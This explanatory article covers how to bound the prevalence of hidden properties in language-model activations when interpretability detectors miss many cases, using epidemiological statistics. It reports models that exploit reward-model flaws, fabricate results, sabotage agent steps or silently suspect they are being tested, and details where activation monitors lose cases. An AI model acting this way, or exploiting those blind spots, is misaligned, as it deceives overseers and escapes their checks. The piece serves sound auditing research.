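# Reporting how common a hidden property is in neural network activations when the detector misses most cases

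## Hidden properties, activations and the tools that read them

Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, have built tools that read a language model's internal states and look for things the model represents but doesn't write down, such as the possibility that its task is a test, or the fact that a figure it has just reported is invented. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the use of one such tool in the pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Such audits often produce a count of flagged cases, which is hard to interpret because the tools miss many cases.

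Suppose an auditor runs a tool over 500 transcripts (records of a model's conversations or tasks) and it flags 12. This could mean that the hidden property is rare and the tool found nearly every instance, or that a fifth of the transcripts have the property and the tool found only about one in ten of them. To tell which, the auditor needs to know something about how the tool flags a transcript and at which steps it can miss a case.

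### What it means to represent something without stating it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token position, and each of these lists is called an activation. Most of the tools below read the residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its contribution. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) worked with 28 layers of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A response of 1,000 tokens has 28,000 activations across those layers.

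An activation represents a piece of information if a reader can recover that information from its numbers or if later layers use it. For example, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, studied 20 versions of the open model Gemma-2-9B-IT that an earlier team had trained to play Taboo, in which the model helps a user guess a secret word without stating it. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the reply, but a tool can sometimes read it from the activations.

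Recovering a word does not prove that the model was using it at that moment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such use in a toy case. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers shifted the activation at a single prompt token from "reward" towards "penalty", odd answers became more common. So the unmentioned reward information was influencing the answer, at least in this setup, which the team describes as brittle.

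In borderline cases, a model's activations may represent several clues that a user is Irish but not the conclusion itself. Anthropic's summary of the activation oracle work warns that a powerful reading tool might infer the conclusion from the clues and report it as the model's. Whether such a transcript has the property depends on how the property is defined, so an auditor has to settle the definition before counting.

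### How each tool reaches a yes or a no

The simplest tool is the linear probe. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe it as a logistic regression on the residual stream at a single layer and token. From labelled examples the probe learns a weight for each number in the activation, and it computes a score

s = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the activation, w the weights, b a constant and σ a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The answer is yes if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold cuts false alarms and loses more true cases. Each property needs its own probe.

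A transcript has many tokens, so researchers also have to decide how to combine the scores. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, trained probes for three kinds of misleading report by AI agents, scored every token that the agent wrote, and used the highest score for the whole run. They replayed the transcripts of various agents through one open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations. Such probes can detect what GLM-4.7-Flash represents about the transcript, but not information that the original agent had and left out of it.

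A sparse autoencoder takes an activation apart. It rewrites the activation as a weighted sum of entries from a fixed dictionary,

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …,

in which each d is a learned direction, or feature, and nearly all the weights a are zero. Nobody tells the autoencoder which features to learn. Afterwards a person or another language model looks at the texts on which a feature has its largest weights and gives the feature a name. The answer is yes when the relevant feature fires, meaning that its weight rises above zero or above some cut-off.

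A sparse autoencoder misses every case of a property if its dictionary has no feature for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. The autoencoder had features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting the reward model. Feature recovery can also depend on training settings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, describes a synthetic test with 128 known features in which recovery changed with how the designers allocated sparsity and which firing frequencies they targeted. The survey does not extend that result to real language.

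An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues write a prompt with placeholder tokens and a question, for example "Is this statement true?". At an early layer of the oracle, they add one activation to the vector at each placeholder, after rescaling the activation to match that vector's size. The oracle then replies in ordinary language, and for a yes-or-no question the reply is the result. Testing for a new property requires no new training. But the oracle isn't trained to express uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues report that it frequently guesses, so a "no" may be weak evidence that the property is absent. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rephrasings of a question changed the scores by about 10% in either direction.

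The natural language autoencoder (NLA) works without a question. It consists of two language models. The activation verbalizer receives one activation and writes a short text about it. The activation reconstructor receives only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training pushes both models to make the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

as small as possible, where z is the text and AR(z) the rebuilt vector. A text that allows a good reconstruction must carry much of what the activation holds. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated captured 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. The objective contains no reward for truth or for readable prose, and the texts do include false statements.

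Each text still has to be classified as a yes or a no. To measure unspoken suspicion of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated a text for each token, and had another language model grade every text. They flagged a transcript if at least one of its 50 texts was graded positive. Two of the researchers also graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. This agreement is high, but it only measures how accurately the grader reads the texts. If the verbalizer's text omits a suspicion, the grader can't detect it.

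### Where an instrument loses a case

The miss rate therefore applies to the whole procedure: the reading tool, the choice of layer and tokens, any grader, and the rule that turns grades or scores into a verdict. "Instrument" here means that whole procedure, so two audits that both used an NLA may have used quite different instruments.

Whether a tool detects a hidden property can depend on which layer it reads, and an auditor who doesn't already know the property has no obvious way to find the right layer. Bazzani and Mossing trained their baseline NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but for six of the Taboo secret words it recovered the word more reliably from early-layer activations than from layer 24. Karvonen and colleagues got better results on three secret-keeping tests with activations from halfway through the model than from three quarters of the way through. In the Claude Haiku 3.5 experiment,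 an NLA that read a layer just before the midpoint produced texts about exploiting the reward model, while NLAs at two thirds of the depth produced texts that mentioned specific biases but never the underlying motive.

The choice of token raises the same difficulty. In Bazzani and Mossing's Taboo tests, the NLA's texts mentioned the secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. One of Karvonen and colleagues' oracles, trained only on questions about system prompts, named the secret word 4.4% of the time when given activations from the whole prompt and 21.6% of the time when given only those from the token that opens the assistant's turn.

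Random sampling avoids the need to guess the right position, but it can miss every token where the property is readable. If the property is readable at 1% of the tokens in a response, fifty random tokens will miss all of them with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. At 5% of tokens, that probability falls to about 8%. Reading every token would prevent these misses, but an NLA writes roughly 500 tokens of text for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

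Averaging neighbouring activations before reading them takes less computation. Bazzani and Mossing found that the effect depends on how widely the information is spread. Recovery of the Taboo word fell steadily as the averaging window grew. Fabricated facts left traces along the whole invented passage, and detection improved until the window grew longer than the passage.

Even when it reads the right activation, the tool may miss a property. Bazzani and Mossing list three possible reasons why information fails to show up in an NLA's text. The activation may not contain the information, the information may contribute too little to reconstruction for training to reward mentioning it, or training may reward mentioning it but the verbalizer may not have learned to do so yet. Their evidence for the second reason is that, later in training, texts became less informative about the historical period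 of a book excerpt and about methods for solving maths problems, while reconstruction kept improving. An NLA can therefore get worse at detecting a given property even as it gets better at reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add a more speculative possibility, that models encode some information, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor, in a form that no verbalizer can put into words.

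The grader and the cut-off also affect which texts count. The grader for suspicion of testing had to separate texts that refer to a test from texts that only describe the style of a task. It counted a text that mentioned a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a well-known science benchmark) and rejected one that described an Indian chemistry exam. Reasonable people could draw that line elsewhere. In Bazzani and Mossing's fabrication tests, a language model scored each text from 0 to 10 for signs that the model being studied knew it was inventing something, and any score below 7 counted as a miss.

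These losses compound. An instrument that keeps 80% of the remaining cases at each of four steps ends up with 41% of them.

### Hits, misses and the unit of counting

If we knew the true label of each of the 500 transcripts, we could summarize the audit in a table of counts. These numbers are invented and match the pessimistic reading of the 12 flags.

| | Property present | Property absent | Total |
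|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 90 | 398 | 488 |
| Total | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Four quantities follow from it:

- Prevalence (π) is the true share of units that have the property: 100/500, or 20%.
- The detection rate (p) is the share of units that the instrument flags: 12/500, or 2.4%.
- Sensitivity (S) is the probability that the instrument flags a unit that has the property: 10/100, or 10%.
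- The false-positive rate (F) is the probability that the instrument flags a unit that lacks the property: 2/400, or 0.5%.

Clinicians sometimes use "detection rate" to mean sensitivity, which is different from p. In the optimistic reading of the audit, 10 transcripts have the property. The instrument flags 9 of them and wrongly flags 3 of the other 490, which gives the same 12 flags. Prevalence is then 2% and sensitivity 90%.

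The auditor sees only the right-hand column. In medicine, doctors can often fill in the other two. A stool test for bowel cancer misses some patients, but doctors can examine a group of people by endoscopy and count how many of the confirmed cancers the stool test had caught. Auditors usually have no comparable way to confirm a hidden property of a language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the model's true belief is unobservable.

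Researchers can establish what a model believes in some special situations. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that a model believes a statement if the context contains clear evidence for it, if the model asserts it once they remove a pressure to deny it, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. An unspoken suspicion in an ordinary transcript usually meets none of these conditions. Asking the model afterwards is not a reliable check either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the question can prompt the model to reread the whole context and draw conclusions it had not drawn at the time, and that the answer's accuracy depends on the model's honesty.

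All four quantities also depend on what counts as one unit. The 12 flagged transcripts are 2.4% of 500 transcripts. If the instrument reads 50 tokens in each transcript and each flag comes from a single token, the same 12 detections are about 0.05% of 25,000 tokens. Whether the property is present can also depend on the unit. Hollinsworth and colleagues label agent runs step by step, so one transcript may contain innocent steps followed by sabotage.

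Sensitivity and the false-positive rate both change when the unit changes from a single text to a whole episode. Bazzani and Mossing generated 48 texts per fabrication and reported the share of texts that reached the cut-off. Suppose an instrument also generates 48 texts per episode, and detects a fabrication in 5% of texts about fabrications and raises a false alarm in 1% of texts about honest passages. If it flags an episode whenever any text is positive, and the texts are independent, its sensitivity is 91% and its false-positive rate is 38%. A sensitivity for single texts therefore cannot be compared with a detection rate for transcripts.

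## When a detection rate is a lower bound

The 500-transcript audit has a detection rate of 2.4%, which is far below the prevalence in the pessimistic reading (20%) but slightly above the prevalence in the optimistic reading (2%). The instrument misses cases in both readings, so an auditor who knows only that it misses some can't conclude that the prevalence is at least 2.4%.

The relation between the two rates is a piece of bookkeeping that epidemiologists use for medical tests. Correct flags make up a share πS of all units, and false positives make up a share (1 − π)F. Adding them gives

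p = πS + (1 − π)F.

For now, p, S and F are true long-run rates and not estimates from a sample.

### False positives against misses

If we require p ≤ π and move πS to the other side, we get

F(1 − π) ≤ (1 − S)π.

The left side is the share of all units that the instrument flags wrongly, and the right side is the share it misses. So the detection rate is at most the prevalence exactly when there are no more false positives than misses. The pessimistic reading has 2 false positives and 90 misses, and the optimistic one has 3 false positives and 1 miss.

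A detector that misses most cases can still overstate prevalence if its false positives outnumber its misses. Suppose a detector catches 5% of true cases and flags 3% of everything else, and is run on 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 have the property. It flags 5 of the 100 and 297 of the other 9,900, for a detection rate of 3.02%, about three times the true prevalence of 1%. If 500 of the transcripts had the property instead, the detection rate would be 3.10%, below the true prevalence of 5%. The two detection rates are almost the same, so an auditor could not tell from the flags alone whether the rate was too high or too low.

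Solving the condition for π shows where the switch happens:

π ≥ F / (1 − S + F).

For the instrument above, the threshold is 3.06%. When S is small and the property is rare, the condition is roughly F < π. If 1 transcript in 200 has the property, a weak instrument therefore gives a lower bound only if it flags fewer than about 1 in 200 of the transcripts that lack it. Accurate instruments can also overstate prevalence. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a test with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. At a true prevalence of 1%, about 1.9% of people test positive.

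The condition can't serve as a check because it contains π, the quantity the auditor wants to know. The auditor can instead subtract the largest plausible contribution of false positives from the detection rate.

### Bounds on prevalence

Sensitivity can't exceed 1. Putting S = 1 into the equation makes the right side as large as it can be, so p ≤ π + (1 − π)F, and therefore

π ≥ (p − F) / (1 − F).

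An auditor can compute this bound without knowing anything about S. The bound gets smaller as F grows, so an auditor who knows only an upper limit on F can use that limit and still get a valid lower bound.

For an upper bound, note that the false-positive term (1 − π)F can't be negative. Dropping it gives p ≥ πS, and therefore

π ≤ p / S.

In the pessimistic reading (S = 10%, F = 0.5%), the lower and upper bounds are 1.9% and 24%, and the true prevalence is 20%. In the optimistic reading, the bounds are 1.8% and 2.7%, and the true prevalence is 2%. The lower bounds are nearly equal even though one prevalence is ten times the other. A lower bound is close to the true prevalence only when the instrument finds nearly every case. When the instrument misses a large or unknown share of cases, the auditor can report that prevalence is at least some value, which is called a sensitivity-limited lower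 bound.

The upper bound becomes useless as the sensitivity S approaches zero. When p is 2.4%, the bound is 24% at a sensitivity of 10%, 48% at 5%, and 100% at 2.4%.

If the auditor can confirm that some fraction of the flagged units have the property, then p times that fraction is also a valid lower bound, whatever S and F are, because every confirmed flag is a case. In medicine, this confirmation can come from a second, independent test on everyone who tested positive, which Cai and colleagues recommend, but auditors of language models usually have no such test.

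Economists call this approach partial identification. The researcher states assumptions that are easy to defend and reports every value they allow, rather than adding assumptions until the data yield a single number. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, applied it to the first weeks of the pandemic. They assumed that every positive test was correct (F = 0) and that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative were infected. They describe the lower bound as easy to get and a credible, informative upper bound as harder. Their intervals for the infection rate on 6 April 2020 were 0.1% to 51.7% for Illinois, 0.8% to 64.5% for New York, and 0.3% to 51.0% for Italy.

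Most of that width comes from people who hadn't been tested. Only about 0.5% of the population of Illinois had taken a test, mostly because they had symptoms, and Manski and Molinari assumed only that the untested were infected no more often than the tested. An auditor has the same problem if they pick out suspicious-looking transcripts instead of drawing them at random. If the 500 transcripts were hand-picked from a collection of 10,000, the 12 flags would support a lower bound of about 0.12% for the collection, before allowing for false positives.

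### The corrected estimate

An auditor who knows both S and F can solve for prevalence exactly. Writing the equation as p = F + π(S − F) gives

π = (p − F) / (S − F).

This adjustment is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978), which showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence. For the pessimistic reading, it gives the correct prevalence of (2.4 − 0.5)/(10 − 0.5), or 20%.

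The correction divides by S − F, the range over which the detection rate moves as prevalence rises from 0 to 100%. If that range is narrow, a small error in the detection rate becomes a large error in the estimate. Suppose F is 0.5% and the instrument flags 14 of the 500 transcripts instead of 12. With S at 90%, the corrected estimate rises by less than half a percentage point. With S at 3%, it rises by 16 points, from 76% to 92%. When S equals F, the instrument flags affected and unaffected units equally often, so the flags carry no information about prevalence.

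Errors in F can matter just as much. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) works through a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a validation study, the test had a sensitivity of 94% and a false-positive rate, F, of 3.1%, so the corrected prevalence is 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. The validation study included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. In the paper's variance formula, the uncertainty from estimating F on those 32 people accounts for about four fifths of the total variance.

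The estimator can also return impossible values: the corrected prevalence is negative if p is below the assumed F and exceeds 100% if p is above the assumed S. Edwards and colleagues treat such results as evidence that the assumed error rates are wrong or don't carry over to the study population. Auditors can therefore use them to check the assumed rates. For example, if an instrument recovers known content in 1% of controls but flags 2.4% of real transcripts, and false positives can't explain the difference, then its sensitivity to the hidden property must be higher than 1%.

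### A worked audit with sampling error

In practice, the auditor has three counts instead of three known rates. Suppose that the instrument flags

- 12 of 500 audited transcripts,
- 0 of 400 negative controls, which are transcripts that should lack the property,
- 30 of 100 positive controls, which are transcripts whose activations encode some known content that the instrument ought to report.

Building such controls and checking whether a recovery rate on them applies to the hidden property are separate problems. Here we assume that the controls are suitable and that all the transcripts are independent draws.

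The corrected estimate is 2.4% divided by 30%, or 8%. To see how far off it could be, we calculate limits on each rate directly from the binomial distribution, without a bell-curve approximation. The lower limit on p is the rate that would produce 12 or more flags in 500 with a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate that would produce 12 or fewer with the same probability. When none of n cases is flagged, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 0.92% for the 400 negative controls.

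| Count | Observed rate | 97.5% lower limit | 97.5% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 500 audited | 2.4% | 1.25% | 4.15% |
| 0 of 400 negative controls | 0% | 0% | 0.92% |
| 30 of 100 positive controls | 30% | 21.2% | 40.0% |

For the lower bound on prevalence, we combine the lowest plausible detection rate with the highest plausible false-positive rate:

(1.25% − 0.92%) / (1 − 0.92%) ≈ 0.33%.

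For the upper bound, we combine the highest plausible detection rate with the lowest plausible sensitivity:

4.15% / 21.2% ≈ 19.6%.

So the audit supports a prevalence between about 0.3% and 20%. Each end of this interval depends on two confidence limits, each of which fails at most 2.5% of the time. Each end is therefore wrong at most 5% of the time, and the whole interval at most 10%. An auditor who wants 95% confidence in both ends together needs 98.75% limits, which lower the bottom end to about 0.04%.

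The lower bound of 0.33% does not use the positive controls. If the auditor trusted them to show that sensitivity is at most 40%, the denominator would shrink from about 99% to about 39%, and the lower bound would rise to 0.84%. But that higher bound could be too high if the hidden property is easier to read than the known content in the controls, while the 0.33% bound would still hold.

A common shortcut is to treat S and F as known, which produces a much narrower interval. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* lists several standard methods that do this while putting exact limits on the detection rate. In our audit, this means dividing 1.25% and 4.15% by 30%, which gives 4.2% to 13.8%. Rogan and Gladen's interval allows for uncertain S and F, but it uses a bell-curve approximation. Because the instrument flagged none of the negative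 controls, the approximate formula assigns zero uncertainty to F, and the interval runs from 2.9% to 13.1%. Its lower end is nearly nine times the 0.33% that the exact limits support.

Simulations by Cai and colleagues show how such approximations fail. They set the true prevalence to 1.2% and the false-positive rate to 0.4%, and simulated 371 negative controls for each survey. Intervals meant to contain the true prevalence 95% of the time did so 89% of the time with the bell-curve method, 90% with a simple bootstrap, which resamples from the observed rates, and 98% with their own exact method. The exact method checks every combination of p, S and F that the counts make plausible, and rejects a candidate prevalence only if the data would be surprising under all of those combinations.

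Suppose the instrument had flagged 2 of the 400 negative controls. The corrected estimate would still be well above zero, at 6.4%. But the upper limit on F would be 1.79%, which is above the detection rate's lower limit of 1.25%. All 12 flags could then be false positives, so the lower bound on prevalence would be zero. Even one flagged control would reduce the bound to zero, because it would put the upper limit on F at 1.39%.

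More negative controls can fix this. If the instrument's true false-positive rate is 0.5%, we expect it to flag about 10 of 2,000 controls. With 10 flagged, the upper limit on F is 0.92%, the same as for 0 of 400, and the lower bound returns to 0.33%.

### When the instrument flags nothing

Suppose that the instrument flags none of the 500 audited transcripts. The lower bound is then zero, and the auditor can only give an upper bound. The upper limit on the detection rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/500), or 0.74%. Someone who forgot about misses might report that at most 0.74% of transcripts have the property. Dividing by the lower limit on sensitivity gives the right figure:

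0.74% / 21.2% ≈ 3.5%.

So the property could be present in 17 of the 500 transcripts even though the instrument flagged none. The upper bound holds for any false-positive rate F. To get the limit below 1% with the same controls, an auditor would need about 1,740 transcripts with no flags.

The upper limit on prevalence depends heavily on the positive controls. If the instrument had recovered the known content in 5 of 100 controls, the lower limit on sensitivity would be 1.6%, and zero flags in 500 would be compatible with a prevalence of up to 45%. With 3 of 100 recovered, the calculated upper limit on prevalence is above 100%, so the audit doesn't rule out any prevalence. The same is true of an audit with no positive controls. Readers can therefore infer very little about prevalence from a report of no cases unless it includes a recovery rate.

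### How many transcripts a weak instrument needs

An auditor may only want to know whether the property occurs at all. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that it takes about ln(1/η)/ε random draws to hit a case of frequency ε at least once, with a failure probability of at most η. If the detector catches only a fraction S of the cases, ε becomes πS, where π is the property's prevalence, so the number of draws needed grows in proportion to 1/S.

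Estimating the prevalence takes many more transcripts. When S and F are known exactly, the standard error of the corrected estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/n) / (S − F),

where n is the number of audited transcripts. The table below gives the n needed when the true prevalence is 5%.

| Sensitivity | To flag at least one true case with 95% probability | For a standard error of 1 point, F = 0 | For a standard error of 1 point, F = 1% |
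|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67 | 531 | 651 |
| 30% | 200 | 1,642 | 2,842 |
| 10% | 600 | 4,975 | 17,642 |
| 5% | 1,199 | 9,975 | 74,100 |

Without false positives, halving a low sensitivity roughly doubles the number of transcripts needed. With a false-positive rate of 1%, lowering sensitivity from 10% to 5% more than quadruples it. Most of the flags are then false, so the lower sensitivity shrinks the denominator but hardly reduces the noise in p.

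Srivastava also has a formal result for instruments that read a model's internals. In that paper γ is the sum of sensitivity and specificity minus 1, which is the same as S − F. The theorem states that

18/(γ²ε_R²) · ln(12/η)

samples are enough. The ε_R here is a tolerance on deployment risk, meaning the average loss once the model is in use, and not on prevalence. The theorem also seems to contain an error. It relies on corrected estimates of the average loss on affected and unaffected inputs, and these are biased when the property is rare. For example, with sensitivity and specificity of 80%, a prevalence of 10%, and a loss of 1 on affected inputs and 0 elsewhere, the supposedly unbiased estimate of the loss on affected inputs averages 0.40 instead of 1.

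The part of the proof about prevalence does not depend on that step. It implies that ln(2/η)/(2γ²t²) samples are enough to estimate the true prevalence to within t, so the number grows with the inverse square of S − F. For S = 30%, F = 0, a tolerance of 2 points and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 51,000 samples. This is far more than the 1,642 in the table because the proof covers the noisiest possible case, a detection rate of 50%. That many samples will be enough, but the formula is a poor guide for planning when the property is rare because it overstates the number needed.

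Cai and colleagues point out that the interval doesn't shrink to zero however many transcripts the survey includes, because S and F remain uncertain. If our auditor ran the instrument on a practically unlimited number of transcripts and the detection rate stayed at 2.4%, with the same 400 negative and 100 positive controls, the interval would still run from 1.5% to 11.3%.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

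Uncertainty about false positives has undermined a prominent prevalence claim before. In early April 2020, a Stanford team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for the make-up of the sample, the team reported that between 2.5% and 4.2% of the county had been infected. This was 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases, and it implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of those it infected, compared with estimates of 0.5% to 1% from places with large outbreaks.

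Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the data. In the control data they used, the test had given 2 positives among 401 samples known to lack antibodies, and had detected 103 of 122 samples known to have them. The false-positive count is nearly the same as in our audit, which had 2 flags in 400 negative controls. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, about 17 of the 50 positive results would be false. At 1.5%, all 50 would be false, and a test with that rate would still give two or fewer false positives in 401 samples about 6% of the time. The exact lower limit on the detection rate is 1.1%, which is below the exact upper limit of 1.8% on the false-positive rate F, so the lower bound on prevalence is zero.

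Gelman and Carpenter used a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of possible values for prevalence, sensitivity and specificity and weights each combination by how well it fits all three counts. Their 95% interval for prevalence among people like those in the sample was 0 to 1.8%. In *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*, Gelman and Vehtari (2022) ran the same model on the same counts and got an interval of 0.09% to 1.84%, so the first interval's lower limit of zero shouldn't be taken too literally. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) found that the distribution of plausible prevalences has a second peak at zero, which bell-curve approximations can miss. No one disputed that the county had some infections, but critics objected that the survey couldn't distinguish the Stanford team's figures from a prevalence near zero.

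The Stanford team then gathered more control data, bringing the total to 16 false positives in 3,324 samples. Cai and colleagues, who include two members of the original team, calculated exact intervals for the unadjusted prevalence. The interval was 0 to 2.06% with the first 371 negative controls and 0.68% to 1.87% with all 3,324. The additional controls restored a lower bound above zero, provided that all 3,324 samples can be treated as one group.

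Gelman and Carpenter rejected that assumption. The controls came from 13 sets, and the results differed between sets by more than chance would explain. In Gelman and Vehtari's notebook, one set had no false positives in 1,102 samples, while another had 4 in 150. Nobody knew which of these rates applied to the people in the survey. When Gelman and Carpenter allowed both error rates to vary freely between sets, the interval widened to 0–16%. The upper end was high because of sensitivity, which had been measured on only three sets, with recovery rates of 92%, 73% and 71%. Under the stronger assumption that the error rates differ only moderately between sets, the interval was 0.1% to 2.1%.

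Cai and colleagues defend the survey's controls on other grounds, arguing that most of the apparent false positives came from people who were sampled during the pandemic and had probably been infected without anyone knowing. If so, the counts overstate the false-positive rate, and the survey's lower bound was lower than it needed to be. Surveying more people couldn't settle this disagreement, which is about what the controls contained and how closely they resembled the people in the survey.

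The same question can arise in an audit even if the instrument flags none of the negative controls. Suppose the 400 controls are 100 transcripts each from coding, mathematics, casual conversation and role play, while the audited transcripts are all coding tasks. If the false-positive rate differs between these kinds of text, only the 100 coding controls are relevant. The upper limit on F then rises from 0.92% to 3.6%, and the lower bound on prevalence falls from 0.33% to zero.

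## Experiments with content known to be encoded

The worked audit assumed that 100 positive controls were available. To build such controls, an experimenter must either plant known content in a model or set up a task in which the model should represent that content. The recovery rate is the share of controls on which the instrument reports the content.

### What a positive control has to establish

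A recovery rate estimates sensitivity only if the activations really contained the content. Suppose they contained it in a fraction c of the controls, and the instrument reported it in none of the others. The recovery rate r is then

r = cS.

In the worked audit, the instrument recovered the content in 30 of 100 controls. If only 60 of those controls had encoded the content, the sensitivity would be 30 of 60, or 50%, and the corrected prevalence estimate would drop from 8% to 4.8%. The upper bound p/r would still hold, because r is smaller than S, but it would be higher than necessary.

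Leaks of the content into the surrounding text are more dangerous. An activation carries much of the recent text, so a reading tool can pass a control by reproducing nearby words. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) calls this text inversion. An auditor who measured recovery on leaky controls would overstate the tool's sensitivity to unwritten content and set the upper bound on prevalence too low. The experimenter therefore needs evidence that the activations contain the content and that the surrounding text doesn't reveal it.

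Bazzani and Mossing built several such tests for Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the texts in all of them except the injected-concept test, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 did most of the judging.

| Content | Test items | Where the NLA reads | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 20 Taboo models, 100 prompts each | Token that opens the assistant's turn | The judge names the word in three guesses from one text |
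| Injected concept | 58 concepts, 48 web documents | Layer 24, after an injection at layer 12 | The judge finds the concept in the text |
| Author's age | 901 blog posts, 3 age groups | 8 random tokens | The judge infers the right group |
| Historical period | 996 book excerpts, 3 periods | 4 random tokens | The judge infers the right period |
| Native language | 849 English essays, 9 languages | 5 random tokens | The judge infers the right language |
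| Fabricated result | Episodes from 62 impossible tasks, 48 texts each | Window around the end of the invented value | The judge scores a text 7 or more out of 10 for signs of fabrication |
| Method behind a maths answer | 4,913 problems, 5 texts each | Colon after the final "Answer" | The judge finds a plausible method in at least one text |

These scores are not on a common scale. A tool that picked up nothing about an author's age would still be right a third of the time. If each document either reveals the right class or leaves the judge guessing among k classes, an accuracy of A corresponds to a recovery rate of

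(A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

If the tool guesses at random among the three classes whenever it fails to recover the content, 60% accuracy means it recovers the content in only 40% of cases. The maths score counts a success if any of five texts mentions a method, so a tool that mentions one in 20% of independent texts would score 67%. The judge also sees the maths problem and checks only for a plausible method, which may not be the one the model used.

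### Secret words

In the Taboo tests, the evidence that the content is present comes from the model's training and behaviour. A model that gives fitting hints about its secret word must represent something about the word while it answers, but this evidence doesn't show at which layer or token it does so.

A failure at layer 24 is therefore ambiguous, since the word might not be encoded at that layer. But for the six words that the NLA recovered more reliably from early layers, at least some of the failures at layer 24 are real misses, because the word was readable elsewhere in the same computation.

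The judge's three guesses could also produce lucky hits. Torrielli and colleagues measured this directly. They took four open models with public NLAs and fine-tuned versions of each to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". They then gave every version the same prompts, which asked for the secret but contained none of the three words. A version's own word appeared in the NLA's texts at 12 to 25% of token positions, and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the prompts were identical, text inversion can't explain the difference. Each version serves as a positive control for its own word and a negative control for the other two.

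Another way to isolate planted content is to subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the secret word from these differences for most of their Taboo models.

Bazzani and Mossing's 2,000 texts come from only 20 models. If some words are much easier to recover than others, a confidence interval that treats the texts as independent will be too narrow. To estimate the recovery rate more precisely, an experimenter should add secret words before adding prompts.

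### Injected concepts

An injection gives the experimenter the most control over the content. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 write 64 pairs of passages for each concept, and used the contrast within the pairs to compute a direction v of length 1 in Qwen3-8B's activations. They then added this direction at layer 12, at every token of an unrelated web document:

h ← h + αmv.

Here m is the median length of an activation at that layer, and α sets the strength. The model computed its remaining layers as usual, and the NLA read the result.

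Injecting a vector at layer 12 guarantees that it is in the activation there, but not that it carries the intended concept. Bazzani and Mossing checked this from the model's behaviour. They dropped xylophones because the xylophone vector did not make Qwen talk about xylophones. They also chose layer 12 because injections there changed the model's output most effectively and coherently.

Most of the tests used α = 1, which gave the added vector the same length as a typical activation. That may be a much stronger signal than an unspoken suspicion produces. Varying α would show how recovery falls as the signal weakens, but nobody knows which value of α corresponds to a naturally occurring thought.

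### Attributes of a text or its author

The tests on age, period and native language use ordinary documents with no planted content. Bazzani and Mossing chose attributes that could help a model predict the next word but that it probably hadn't learned to report during training. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer.

To check that Qwen3-8B encoded information it couldn't report, the researchers asked it for each attribute in 32 phrasings. They gave it either the document or only the NLA's texts about activations at four to eight random tokens of that document. For almost every phrasing, Qwen was more accurate with the NLA's texts. The NLA's verbalizer received only the activations, so the information must have come from them.

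It is less clear whether Qwen3-8B or the verbalizer made the inference. Qwen3-8B may have represented an essay's author as a Thai speaker, or it may have represented only some grammatical habits from which the verbalizer inferred that the author spoke Thai. Before the main training, the verbalizer learned from descriptions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, so it may have learned to make inferences that Qwen3-8B doesn't.

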